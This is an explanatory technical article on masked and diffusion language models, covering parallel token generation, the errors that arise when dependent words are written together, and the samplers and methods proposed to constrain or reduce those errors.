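# Controlling language models that write many words at once: masked and diffusion models under parallel generation

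## How masked and diffusion language models write text

Masked and diffusion language models write text by filling in or revising many positions at once. Most chatbots run on autoregressive models, which write one word at a time from left to right. Writing many words at once is faster, but it changes what a developer can promise about the result, because the model chooses each word in a pass separately from the others, while a rule or a tone usually involves several words together. How much a developer can establish about such a model before releasing it is an open question, and the answer depends on how the model writes.

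### Tokens, distributions and left-to-right writing

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is the list of all the tokens it can use. DiffusionGemma, an experimental diffusion model from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). For any position in a text, the model can compute a probability for each token in the vocabulary. These probabilities make up the per-position distribution (papers also say "marginal"), which includes, for example, the probability that position three holds "in". A joint distribution covers several positions and gives a probability to each combination of tokens at those positions, such as "in" at position three with "drawer" at position six.

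No program can write out the joint distribution of even a short sentence, since six positions and 262,000 tokens make more than 10³² combinations. Autoregressive models get round this with the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor on the right is the distribution of one token given all the earlier tokens, and the product is exactly the joint distribution. The model draws the first token, adds it to the text, then draws the second given the first, and continues this way to the end. In their survey *Discrete Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) identify two drawbacks. Writing n tokens takes n sequential passes of the model, and the model can't change a token it has written, whatever comes after it.

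The sequential passes also leave hardware idle. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* points out that most of the time in a pass goes into moving the model's weights from memory to the processor, so serving 256 users in one pass takes nearly as long as serving one. DiffusionGemma uses the idle capacity to process 256 positions of a single user's text at once.

### Masks and random tokens

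A masked language model learns to predict hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To train it, its developer replaces some of the tokens in ordinary text with a mask, a special symbol that means "unknown here". BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, made the method famous, mainly for classifying text and finding answers in it. BERT's developers masked only a small share of the tokens, so it was never trained on text with most of the words missing.

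A masked diffusion model is trained on texts in which a random share of the tokens is hidden, from almost none to all of them. As Yu, Li and Wang (2025) explain in *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*, the diffusion training objective then reduces to a simple penalty for each hidden token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, multiplied by a weight that depends on the level of masking. Because the model learns to fill in any number of hidden tokens, it can generate text by starting with every token hidden.

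A uniform-state diffusion model learns to recover training text corrupted with random tokens instead of masks. One corruption step at rate β leaves each token unchanged with probability 1 − β. With probability β, a masked diffusion process replaces the token with a mask, while a uniform-state process replaces it with a token drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Most of the recent diffusion language models use masks, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026); DiffusionGemma uses random tokens.

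In standard masked diffusion, a token that replaces a mask stays for all the remaining steps, whereas a uniform-state model can change the same position repeatedly. Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, argue that this makes masked models harder to steer. A developer can reduce this difference by adding a remasking rule, which turns a written token back into a mask so that a later step can choose again.

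### One generation loop

Suppose somebody asks where the spare key is, and a masked diffusion model writes a six-word answer, two words per step. The numbers below are invented, each word counts as one token, and an empty box stands for a mask.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| Step 1, top predictions | It 0.82 | is 0.55 | in 0.31 | the 0.74 | kitchen 0.28 | drawer 0.35 |
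| Text after step 1 | It | □ | □ | the | □ | □ |
| Step 2, top predictions | | is 0.71 | in 0.44 | | kitchen 0.48 | drawer 0.52 |
| Text after step 2 | It | is | □ | the | □ | drawer |
| Step 3, top predictions | | | in 0.93 | | kitchen 0.66 | |
| Text after step 3 | It | is | in | the | kitchen | drawer |

In each step, the model makes one pass over the question and the current text and produces a probability distribution over tokens for each masked position. A separate piece of code, the sampler, then selects which tokens to write. In this example, it ranks the positions by the probability of their top token, a rule called confidence ranking, and commits the top tokens at the two highest-ranked positions. A committed token stays fixed unless a revision rule reopens it. The sampler discards the other predictions, and the next pass computes new ones from the updated text.

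The extra passes improve the prediction for position three. At the start, the model gives "in" a probability of 0.31, because the key could just as well be on or under something. Once "drawer" is filled in at the end of the sentence, the probability of "in" rises to 0.93. An autoregressive model could not use "drawer" to predict "in", because it writes from left to right and would not have written "drawer" yet.

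Three passes did the work of six. The saving rests on an approximation, which Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, write as a product over the positions filled in one step. For step 2 above it reads:

p(is, drawer | text so far) ≈ p(is | text so far) · p(drawer | text so far)

This does little harm with "is" and "drawer". If the sampler had filled positions three and six together, it could have drawn "on" for one and "drawer" for the other. The next section covers this kind of error.

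### Blocks, and the settings a deployer chooses

As described, the loop needs to know the length of the answer in advance, and it processes the whole text again at every step. Most practical systems therefore write in blocks, as Zhong and colleagues report. The model fills the first block with the loop, freezes it, and starts on the second with the first in view:

p(text) = p(block 1) · p(block 2 | block 1) · p(block 3 | blocks 1 and 2) · …

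The chain rule applies again between blocks, and the system can store and reuse its computations for finished blocks. Within a block, the model can write tokens in any order and in parallel. This method is equivalent to an autoregressive model when each block is one token long, and to the loop in the table when a single block covers the whole answer.

Even models that can revise their tokens cannot change them once they are frozen. According to *One Block Ahead* (2026), DiffusionGemma's sampler accepts a token for only one step at a time, so any token can still change while its block is in progress. Once the block is complete, its tokens are permanent, so the model cannot correct a word in the first block while writing the second.

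A deployer chooses the maximum number of steps, how to rank positions and how much randomness to allow. For DiffusionGemma, Google recommends at most 48 steps per block of 256 tokens, stopping early once the average entropy over the block falls below 0.005 and two passes in a row give the same top tokens. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and is zero when one token has all of it. With this rule, a block takes about 12 steps on average, or around 20 tokens per pass. The sampler ranks positions by a method related to confidence ranking. It accepts tokens in order of increasing entropy until their entropies total roughly 0.1, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. Temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps, which makes later choices less random.

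Block length can be adjusted, but it also depends on how the model was trained. DiffusionGemma, for example, was trained on blocks of 256 tokens. Short blocks are safer for accuracy. Zhong and colleagues found that masked diffusion models with near-autoregressive accuracy tend to use small blocks. One of these models, OpenPangu-7B-Diffusion, reached its best precision with blocks of four tokens and one token committed per step, a setting with almost no parallel generation.

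These settings can decide whether a model works. Partway through its training, DiffusionGemma gave good results with up to 192 steps but often fell into repetitive loops when limited to 48. Google DeepMind needed a further training phase to make the short schedule usable. A test under one schedule is therefore weak evidence of how the same weights will perform under another.

Masked diffusion models can write in any order, but they also make limited use of this freedom. Zhong and colleagues measured the order in which LLaDA2-flash, a masked diffusion model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), settled its tokens. They used Kendall's τ, which equals 1 for strict left-to-right order, and found values above 0.8 within blocks on mathematics, reasoning and code. The model most often wrote line breaks, punctuation, JSON delimiters and stock phrases together. On Sudoku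 variants, however, masked diffusion models tended to fill the easy cells first, regardless of position.

### From masked models to products

People wrote text with masked models before the name "diffusion language model" existed. Yuan and colleagues trace the idea to earlier generators that refined a whole draft over several passes, including work by Ghazvininejad and colleagues from 2019. D3PM, a 2021 framework, put BERT-style masking, random replacement and left-to-right writing into one mathematical scheme. In 2022, MaskGIT applied a confidence-ranked version of iterative refinement to images. Models of that period had about a billion parameters or fewer; much larger ones, LLaDA and Dream, followed in 2025. LLaDA's developers trained 8 billion parameters from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, while Dream's started from the weights of Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model, according to The Decoder's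 *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*. Google previewed Gemini Diffusion in May 2025 and, as Willison (2026) recalls in *DiffusionGemma*, announced nothing more about it until it released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026.

By late 2026 people can download some of these models and buy access to others. Google offers DiffusionGemma's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence but still labels the model experimental. Inception, a start-up, sells access to Mercury 3 at $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens. Its announcement, *Diffusion at Scale* (19 October 2026), reports a speed of 1,068 tokens per second and quality on a par with or above GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Constantin (2026) notes in *Inception's Mercury 3* that the benchmark results are self-reported. In June, researchers at Renmin University and ByteDance released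 iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA. The newest release, *K2-Horizon* (2026), is an open-source family of models with a diffusion mode. Its developers train this mode to write each block in a single step by matching what a frozen autoregressive model would have written token by token.

These products are marketed for their speed, but so far their output is of lower quality than that of autoregressive models. DiffusionGemma wrote 1,479 tokens per second in its developers' tests, compared with 303 for Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it came from. But it scored 69.1 on the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, compared with 88.3 for Gemma 4. Zhong and colleagues tested eight masked diffusion models on 58 benchmarks and found that they performed worse than autoregressive models of similar size.

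### Constraining, steering and auditing

Control can mean several things, and a model may allow one without the others.

Constraining a language model means guaranteeing that its output belongs to a specified set. For example, a shop that feeds a model's output straight into its order system needs every output to be valid JSON, a strict format for structured data, because a single missing bracket makes the order fail.

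Steering changes the probability that a text has some property, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a hotel may want its replies to complaints to sound warm. If steering raises the number of warm replies from 70 in 100 to 95, it has worked, even though five in 100 still sound cold.

Auditing a model means using its outputs, probabilities or internal states to establish what it does and how. For example, a bank might give a model the same loan application under two different names and compare the answers. If the model's weights are open, an outside auditor can also inspect its probabilities and internal computation, while a customer of a closed model can use only what the seller's interface returns.

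Surveys of the field say that diffusion language models are easier to control than autoregressive ones. Yu and colleagues list "Better Controllability" among the main advantages, arguing that a user can fix the length, the format and even the outline of the reasoning by supplying a template for the model to fill. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures, makes the strongest claim, that filling in a canvas of fixed length "inherently provides superior controllability". *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) more cautiously lists controllability among the advantages these models are "widely believed" to have. *Diffusion Language Models for Mobile Edge Agentic AI* (2026) still makes the case for diffusion models, saying that autoregressive models struggle to fill gaps in the middle of a text and to satisfy constraints without special training.

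The testable claim is that bidirectional, iterative generation makes text easier to constrain and steer than left-to-right generation does. The claim does not obviously extend to auditing. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that every token in a block can change at every step, which makes it harder to reconstruct how the model reached an answer.

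The architecture of masked models gives some reason to think they are easier to control than autoregressive ones. A masked model can take a required closing sentence as given and write towards it, even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Schiff and colleagues also found in experiments that diffusion models were more controllable than autoregressive ones under one method of steering, but they tested DNA sequences, small molecules and images, none of which is much like English prose.

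Results on ordinary instructions are less favorable to diffusion. The IFEval benchmark tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a required format, which is close to what the surveys describe. With step-by-step reasoning on, DiffusionGemma scored 97.4 when it wrote by diffusion and 97.2 when it used the same weights to write left to right. With reasoning off, it scored 94.5 by diffusion and 95.7 left to right. Gemma 4 scored higher than both, with or without reasoning.

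DiffusionGemma needed training on Sudoku to solve it, even though a model that sees and revises all the cells at once should do well at a puzzle where every cell constrains others across the whole grid. Before any training on such puzzles, it solved none and used about 41 steps per attempt. After its developers fine-tuned it on Sudoku, it solved 84.4 per cent, using about 11 steps per attempt.

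## What is lost when dependent words are written together

A parallel step chooses each word separately, so it can join words that never occur together. Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, show this with the prompt "Answer is either Harry Potter or Star Wars", followed by two masks. When a diffusion model filled the masks one at a time, it wrote "Harry Potter". When it filled both at once, the most likely result was "Harry Wars".

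### A worked example

Suppose the answer should be "Harry Potter" with probability 0.7 and "Star Wars" with probability 0.3, and the model has learned this perfectly. Its distribution for the first position gives "Harry" 0.7 and "Star" 0.3, and its distribution for the second gives "Potter" 0.7 and "Wars" 0.3. A parallel step draws from each distribution separately, so the probability of a pair is the product of its two words' probabilities.

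| Answer | True probability | Probability in one parallel step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter | 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |
| Star Wars | 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Harry Wars | 0 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| Star Potter | 0 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

Writing both words in one step produces a mismatched pair with probability 0.42, even though the model's distribution for each word is exactly right. Writing one word at a time avoids this, because once "Harry" is in the text, the model gives "Potter" a probability of 1 on the next pass.

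Total correlation measures how strongly the words at several positions depend on one another. It is the sum of the positions' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole combination. For two positions:

TC = H(x₁) + H(x₂) − H(x₁, x₂)

Each position in the example has an entropy of −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88 bits. The pair as a whole also has an entropy of 0.88 bits, since the first word determines the second. The total correlation is therefore 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.88 = 0.88 bits. Total correlation is zero only when the words are independent. It also depends on the text so far. If the prompt had mentioned a wizard, "Harry Potter" would be almost certain and the total correlation would be close to zero.

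Always taking the top token at each position does not reliably prevent mixtures. It works in this example, although the sampler then never writes "Star Wars". It fails if the possible answers are "Harry Potter" with probability 0.4, "Star Wars" with 0.3 and "Clone Wars" with 0.3. The top first word is then "Harry", at 0.4, and the top second word is "Wars", at 0.6, because two of the answers share it. The sampler therefore writes "Harry Wars" every time.

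### Two sources of error

The error of a parallel step has two parts, and better training can remove only one of them. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the approximate one, averaged over outcomes drawn from the true distribution. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

For a group of positions R, let p(x_R) be the true joint distribution given the text so far, p(xᵢ) the true distribution at position i, and πᵢ(xᵢ) the model's distribution there. A parallel step draws from the product of the πᵢ, so its error is:

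D(p ‖ ∏πᵢ) = Σ p(x_R) log₂ [ p(x_R) / ∏πᵢ(xᵢ) ]

Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by ∏p(xᵢ) splits this into two sums:

Σ p(x_R) log₂ [ p(x_R) / ∏p(xᵢ) ] + Σ p(x_R) log₂ [ ∏p(xᵢ) / ∏πᵢ(xᵢ) ]

The left-hand sum is the total correlation. In the right-hand sum, the logarithm of a product becomes a sum of logarithms, each involving the token at a single position. Averaging such a term over whole combinations gives the same result as averaging it over the tokens at that position. This leaves:

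error of the step = total correlation + Σᵢ D(p(xᵢ) ‖ πᵢ)

Suppose a less accurate model gives "Harry" a probability of 0.6 and "Potter" 0.8, when both should be 0.7. The per-position errors add up to 0.07 bits, and the step's total error is 0.95 bits. Perfect training would remove the 0.07 bits but leave the other 0.88, which is the total correlation. The total correlation depends only on the text and on which positions the sampler writes together, not on πᵢ.

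Webb, Shidani and colleagues at Apple derive this split in *Limits of Confidence in Diffusion* (2026) and stress that it holds for any model that draws the tokens in a step separately. In *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues independently reached the same minimum error for models with exact per-position distributions. Sahin, Cevher and colleagues call the two parts model error and joint dependence error in *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), and report that Ben-Hamu and colleagues had separated them in 2025.

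The loss can be large in practice. Ringel, Ali and Romano (2026), in *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, had Dream-7B fill the two positions with the lowest entropy at each step instead of one. Its score fell from 53.7 to 31.1 per cent on the Python problems of HumanEval, but only from 43.9 to 39.7 per cent on the reasoning questions of MMLU-Pro. Small errors matter more in a program, since one mismatched name or bracket can stop it from running.

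### Dependent and entangled groups

Some dependent words only come out in the wrong proportions, while others form combinations that should be impossible. Webb and colleagues call a group of positions entangled if each position can take a certain token separately, but the positions can never take all of those tokens together. "Harry" and "Wars" form such a combination, so the two positions in the example are entangled.

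Entangled groups are only some of the dependent groups. Suppose weather reports read "cold and wet" or "warm and dry" with probability 0.4 each, and "cold and dry" or "warm and wet" with probability 0.1 each. The total correlation between the two adjectives is 0.28 bits. A parallel step gives each of the four reports a probability of 0.25, so half of its reports are of the two rarer kinds, compared with a fifth in the data. The proportions are wrong, but each report could have occurred in the data.

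A low total correlation doesn't rule out impossible outputs. Suppose customers may tick at most one of two boxes on a form, and they tick each box on 10 per cent of forms. The total correlation is only 0.016 bits, far less than for the weather reports. Yet a parallel step ticks both boxes on one form in a hundred, making that form invalid. The boxes are therefore a worse case than the weather reports for a developer who has to guarantee valid forms.

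Zhang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual direction averages over texts that occur in the data, so combinations that never occur there barely affect it. The reverse direction averages over texts the sampler writes, so a single impossible combination makes it infinite.

Checking positions in pairs can miss groups of positions that depend on each other. Webb and colleagues built a synthetic task in which exactly two of ten commands are "add". Any two positions can hold any combination of commands, but no three can all hold "add".

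Writing one token can also make others dependent. Two dice rolls are independent, so a model can safely write both at once. But if the text already gives their total as 8, the rolls are dependent, because a 3 on one die requires a 5 on the other. Whether a group of tokens is safe to write together therefore depends on what the sampler has already written.

### Why per-position distributions cannot certify a group

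Ideally, a sampler would check that the words in a group are independent before writing them together. Webb and colleagues prove that per-position distributions alone are not enough for this check. They construct two joint distributions that have the same per-position distributions, although a parallel step is exact for one and wrong for the other.

The numbers in the Harry Potter table are enough to build both. The first is a text in which the two words are independent and the right-hand column gives the true probabilities. A parallel step reproduces those probabilities exactly.

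If we move 0.21 of the probability from "Harry Wars" to "Harry Potter", and another 0.21 from "Star Potter" to "Star Wars", we get back the original example, with 0.70 for "Harry Potter", 0.30 for "Star Wars" and zero for both mixtures. "Harry" loses 0.21 in one combination and gains 0.21 in another, so its overall probability is still 0.7. The overall probabilities of the other three words are unchanged for the same reason, so the per-position distributions are the same as before.

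A sampler that uses only these distributions gets the same input in both cases, so it selects the same positions with the same probability. If it writes the two words together, it makes no error on the independent text but writes a mixture 42 per cent of the time on the dependent text. The same construction works for any two positions that each have at least two possible tokens. It starts from independence, takes the probability of the less probable of two mixed combinations, and moves that much probability from each mixed combination to the unmixed ones. At least one combination then becomes impossible, although each of its tokens is still possible separately.

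The proof needs three premises:

- Separate draws: the step draws each token independently from its per-position distribution.
- Per-position input: the sampler chooses its group using only per-position distributions, from this pass or earlier ones, and perhaps some unrelated randomness. Rankings by confidence or entropy both meet this condition.
- Open positions: at least two positions in the group have more than one possible token. If a token has probability 1, it is independent of everything else, and the sampler can safely write any number of such tokens together.

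The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that every parallel step goes wrong. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the groups a sampler picks may happen to be independent in a particular kind of text, and they show otherwise only for their synthetic task. A developer may also know something that the distributions leave out, such as that two fields of a form are unrelated. Webb and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence cannot justify parallel writing and that the format of the data has to. They also argue that the same limit applies to samplers that can revise their tokens.

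Confidence can change while the dependence between words stays the same. When Webb and colleagues replaced each command in their task with five interchangeable synonyms, the highest probability at a command position fell from 0.80 to 0.16, but the total correlation of the ten commands stayed at 1.73 bits.

High confidence does limit the damage. If the top token at each of two positions has a probability of 0.99, mixtures can make up at most about 2 per cent of the results, however strongly the positions depend on each other. EB-Sampler, also by Ben-Hamu and colleagues, uses confidence to decide which positions to write together. As Sahin and colleagues describe it, the sampler keeps adding positions while the sum of their entropies, minus the largest one, stays below a limit. The total correlation can't exceed this difference, because the joint entropy of a group is at least as large as the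 entropy of any one position in it.

If the model's distributions are accurate, such a rule caps the loss without any information about which words depend on which. However, the cap is set by the worst case. For the two words in the example, it is 0.88 bits, which equals the actual loss if they are "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars" but is far too high if they are independent. The rule therefore slows down generation when words could safely be written together. Even a strict limit leaves some chance of an impossible combination.

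### Mean-field decoding

Some samplers compare positions with one another using only the per-position distributions. *Mean-Field Parallel Decoding for Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (Zoabi, Ringel and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that scores each masked position on how ready it is to be written. The score starts from the gap between the log-probabilities of the position's top two tokens. The sampler also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to calculate how much the distributions of each pair of positions overlap. It then lowers each position's score according to its overlap with other high-scoring positions, repeats the update once, and writes all the positions whose scores exceed a threshold.

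This method keeps all three premises. It compares distributions across positions, but it calculates every score and overlap from the per-position distributions, which are identical for the two texts in the proof. The overlap also measures how similar two positions' distributions are, not whether their words depend on each other. If one position can be "Harry" or "Star" and another can be "Potter" or "Wars", they share no candidate words, so their overlap is zero and the method applies no penalty for writing them together. Two independent dice rolls have identical distributions, so they receive the largest possible penalty.

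The penalty does catch one common fault, in which neighboring positions predict the same word and the sampler writes it twice. Zoabi and colleagues report that, on LLaDA-8B, the method ran 4.9 times as fast as a standard entropy-based sampler on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while accuracy fell from 79.2 to 76.3 per cent. On HumanEval the speed-up was about the same and accuracy was almost unchanged, at 40.7 per cent compared with 40.2. These results are useful, but the method is a heuristic and the impossibility proof still applies to it in full.

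### Estimating dependence from attention

Other samplers use information from inside the model, so the premise that a sampler's input is only the per-position distributions doesn't apply to them. In a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, each position gathers information from the others, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. Training on the Harry Potter text rewards a link between the two positions, while training on independent words does not. The attention weights can therefore differ between the two texts in the proof even though the per-position distributions are the same.

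*DAPD* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to draw a graph of the masked positions. It averages the attention weights between two positions, in both directions and over the last 30 per cent of the model's layers, and links the positions if the average exceeds a low threshold. The sampler then goes through the positions, starting with those that have the strongest links and the most confident predictions, and selects each one that has no link to a position already selected. It fills the selected positions together and redraws the graph after the next pass. Since the model calculates attention anyway, the method needs no extra passes or training.

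Kim and colleagues tested whether attention scores reflect real dependence by training small masked diffusion models on sequences of nine numbers. Five were random numbers from 0 to 2, and the other four were sums of neighboring pairs, modulo 3. The researchers knew which positions were linked by a sum, so they could check the attention scores against the true links. A linked pair scored higher than an unlinked pair in about 93 per cent of comparisons.

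In another test of DAPD, LLaDA had to answer 2,500 trivia questions, with five unrelated questions in each prompt. With DAPD, it answered 52.1 per cent correctly in an average of 66 steps, compared with 52.6 per cent in 256 steps when it wrote one token at a time. The fastest competing method, Fast-dLLM, which uses a confidence threshold, needed 124 steps for similar accuracy. These prompts are close to an ideal case for DAPD because much of the text is independent. Fast-dLLM tended to finish one stretch of text before starting the next, whereas DAPD worked on all five answers from the start.

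DAPD still draws its tokens separately, so the loss from any dependence it misses is as large as before. It can miss dependence between two words that runs through another word. Suppose there are four words in a row and each depends directly only on its neighbors. The sampler might select the second word, pass over the first and third, and add the fourth. The second and fourth words are not independent, because both depend on the third, which is still masked. Kim and colleagues accept this approximation because a stricter rule would leave very small groups, and they consider such indirect dependence negligible in natural language.

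Once fewer than half the positions are masked, their sampler switches to writing every token whose probability exceeds 0.9, on the grounds that few strong links remain by then. This rule uses only per-position distributions, so the impossibility proof applies again to the tokens written this way.

Attention predicts dependence between positions less accurately in large models than in the small test. Sahin and colleagues took partly written answers from LLaDA and Dream, revealed one token, and measured how much the predictions at seven other positions changed. Within a single partly written answer, the average rank correlation between attention and the size of the change ranged from 0.20 to 0.44 across benchmarks and models (1 is a perfect match). When they pooled all the answers and multiplied attention by the uncertainty of the revealed token, the correlation rose to 0.78–0.84. This higher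 figure is not evidence about attention alone, because it also reflects uncertainty, which comes from a per-position distribution.

Sahin and colleagues' own sampler, ADAS, lowers a position's confidence score if it attends strongly to uncertain positions already chosen for the same pass, instead of excluding it, so a confident enough token can still be written. With few passes, adding this adjustment to existing samplers improved their scores by 9 to 10.5 percentage points on average. Sahin and colleagues caution that low attention between two positions doesn't guarantee that they are independent.

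A sampler that uses attention can still miss the dependence between words it writes together. *DOS* (Zhou, Hu and Huang, 2026) ranks each masked position by its total attention to tokens already in the text. This favors positions that the existing text can determine, but it doesn't measure dependence between the positions in a group. Both blanks in the Harry Potter prompt could attend strongly to the prompt and so both rank near the top. In tests on LLaDA with a single block of 512 tokens, DOS scored 84.3 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 31.7 for confidence ranking. Confidence ranking is a weak baseline in that setting. Kim and colleagues found that LLaDA often ends its answers too early when it uses confidence-based samplers without smaller blocks.

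### Learning to predict dependence

Ringel and colleagues train a small add-on network to predict dependence directly. For each pair of masked positions, it estimates how much revealing the token at one would change the distribution at the other. They measure this change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the Harry Potter example, revealing "Harry" raises the probability of "Potter" from 0.7 to 1, a distance of 0.3. Revealing "Star" raises the probability of "Wars" from 0.3 to 1, a distance of 0.7. The dependence score is the average of these distances weighted by the probability of each first word, 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. For independent words, the score would be zero.

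To train the add-on, Ringel and colleagues hid parts of 100,000 responses, revealed one hidden token at a time and recorded the changes in Dream-7B's predictions. The add-on has 26 million parameters and estimates all the dependence scores from the pass the model already makes. Their sampler, DEMASK, begins each group with the leftmost masked position. It then considers only positions where the top token has a probability above 0.9, and adds the one that depends least on the group so far. It stops before the sum of the dependence scores exceeds 0.04.

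Writing one token at a time, lowest entropy first, averaged 51.8 per cent on three benchmarks. DEMASK averaged 53.3 per cent and ran 1.9 times as fast. KLASS, which writes tokens whose predictions are confident and stable between passes, scored 53.1 per cent at 1.3 times the one-at-a-time speed. DEMASK's advantage over KLASS is mainly speed, because the difference in accuracy is too small to matter. Ringel and colleagues tested DEMASK only on Dream-7B, and another model would need its own add-on.

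This sampler does not rely on per-position inputs alone, because the add-on has learned how positions affect one another. If the scores are exact and a further assumption holds, an accompanying theorem bounds the total variation distance between a parallel step and the model's own joint distribution at 0.04. This means that parallel draws can be paired with joint draws so that they differ in at most 4 per cent of cases.

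The further assumption is that several tokens together never affect a position more than the sum of their separate effects. This can fail for the sums in Kim and colleagues' test data. If all the numbers are hidden, any two of the three numbers in a sum are independent, so every pairwise score is zero, even though any two determine the third. Ringel and colleagues checked the assumption on 5,000 ordinary prompts and responses, revealing up to six tokens at once, and found violations in fewer than 6 per cent of cases. They haven't worked out how errors in the estimated scores affect the bound.

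Even if both conditions hold, the theorem limits the error but does not rule out impossible outputs. The two-box form has a dependence score of 0.02, so a limit of 0.04 would allow the sampler to write both boxes together. It would then tick both in one form out of a hundred. The bound also covers only one step. Over 25 steps, the limits can add up to 1, which guarantees nothing because total variation distance is never larger than 1.

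A sampler can also use extra passes to test for dependence. PUNT, a method described by Ringel and colleagues, splits the masked positions into groups and searches for a set that is approximately independent. The number of passes it needs per step grows with the logarithm of the number of masked positions, so the test uses some of the time saved by parallel writing.

### Changing the predictions, or drawing tokens jointly

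A model can also exchange information between unwritten positions before it commits to any of them. Kawamura and colleagues do this with soft tokens, which replace the plain mask at an unwritten position with a blend of the mask and the most likely words from the previous pass. In their example, the next pass could use the tentative "Harry" at one position when it predicted the other, and "Harry Potter" became the most likely result. The method also beat standard parallel writing across four models and four mathematics and code benchmarks.

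With soft tokens, the predictions depend on guesses about other positions, so they are no longer the exact per-position distributions that the impossibility proof assumes. But the sampler still draws the word at each position separately, and the error split still applies. Suppose the feedback raises the probabilities of "Harry" and "Potter" from 0.7 to 0.95 each. The probability of a mixture falls from 0.42 to about 0.10, but the probability of "Star Wars" also falls, from 0.09 to 0.0025, and the KL divergence from the true distribution rises from 0.88 to 1.82 bits. Soft tokens can therefore make individual answers more coherent while making the overall distribution less accurate.

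Domino drops the separate-draws premise itself. Ahmed, Chebbah and colleagues (2026), in *Domino*, add a small module to a masked diffusion model that they otherwise leave unchanged. At each step, the sampler picks the positions to write at random and goes through them from left to right. It draws the first token from the model's usual distribution. For each later position, the module adjusts the model's raw scores according to the token just drawn:

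new score of word b = model's score of b + ψ(a, b)

Here a is the token just drawn, and ψ is high if the two words fit together and low if they don't. In the Harry Potter example, drawing "Harry" would raise the score of "Potter" before the second draw. The model still makes only one pass per step, and the module adds 2.6 per cent to its parameters. Since the step no longer draws words independently, its error can be lower than the total correlation.

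The module still only approximates the joint distribution, because each token depends directly only on the one drawn before it. Suppose a text should read "One sheep sleeps" or "Two sheep sleep", with equal probability, and the sampler writes all three words in one step. The middle word is the same in both sentences, so when the sampler chooses the verb, the module has no information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Half the time, the sampler writes "One sheep sleep" or "Two sheep sleeps". The module also builds its adjustments from short numerical descriptions of the words, which limits how many separate word pairings it can represent.

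Ahmed and colleagues tested Domino on three collections of text with only four steps per sample. They measured generative perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model. Domino reduced it by a factor of 1.7 to 3.8 with almost no loss of variety. This is evidence of more natural text, but it doesn't show whether the text is correct or obeys a rule. Their closest test of that was on molecules, where Domino produced 1.5 times as many chemically valid samples in a few steps as the unmodified model. Domino cannot guarantee validity, because its adjusted scores still give every word some probability, including "Wars" after "Harry".

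## How many steps a given dependence requires

Generating a text over several steps reduces the loss from dependence between tokens, because each step can use the tokens already written. The number of steps needed depends on how the tokens are related and on what counts as success. High average quality per token can take far fewer steps than a fully correct output.

### Average quality and whole outputs

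Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*, compare two measures. Token error rate is another name for perplexity:

token error rate = 2^(average of −log₂ p(x) / length of x)

Here x is a text from the true source, and p(x) is the probability that the sampler writes it. Sequence error rate is the probability that the sampler writes a text the source could never produce:

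sequence error rate = 1 − Σ p(x), summed over all texts x that the source can produce

If each token has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the average quality per token is the same at every length, but the share of error-free texts falls from 37 per cent at 100 tokens to 0.004 per cent at 1,000.

Feng and colleagues assume that the model's per-position distributions are nearly exact for every partly masked text, and that the sampler picks positions at random. Their favorable result applies to n-gram sources, where each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. Once n − 1 consecutive tokens are written, the text to their left is independent of the text to their right, so the sampler can write on both sides at once without loss. Random writing produces such runs throughout the text, however long it is. The number of steps needed for a given perplexity therefore doesn't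 grow with length. It is on the order of (n − 1)/εⁿ, where ε sets the permitted loss per token.

Because of the constants in its proof, this result applies only to extremely long texts. With n = 3 and ε = 0.1, the schedule takes about 43,000 steps, and the text must have at least 455,000 tokens. In experiments on artificial sources with texts of up to 512 tokens, however, about 64 steps were enough to match the perplexity of an autoregressive model.

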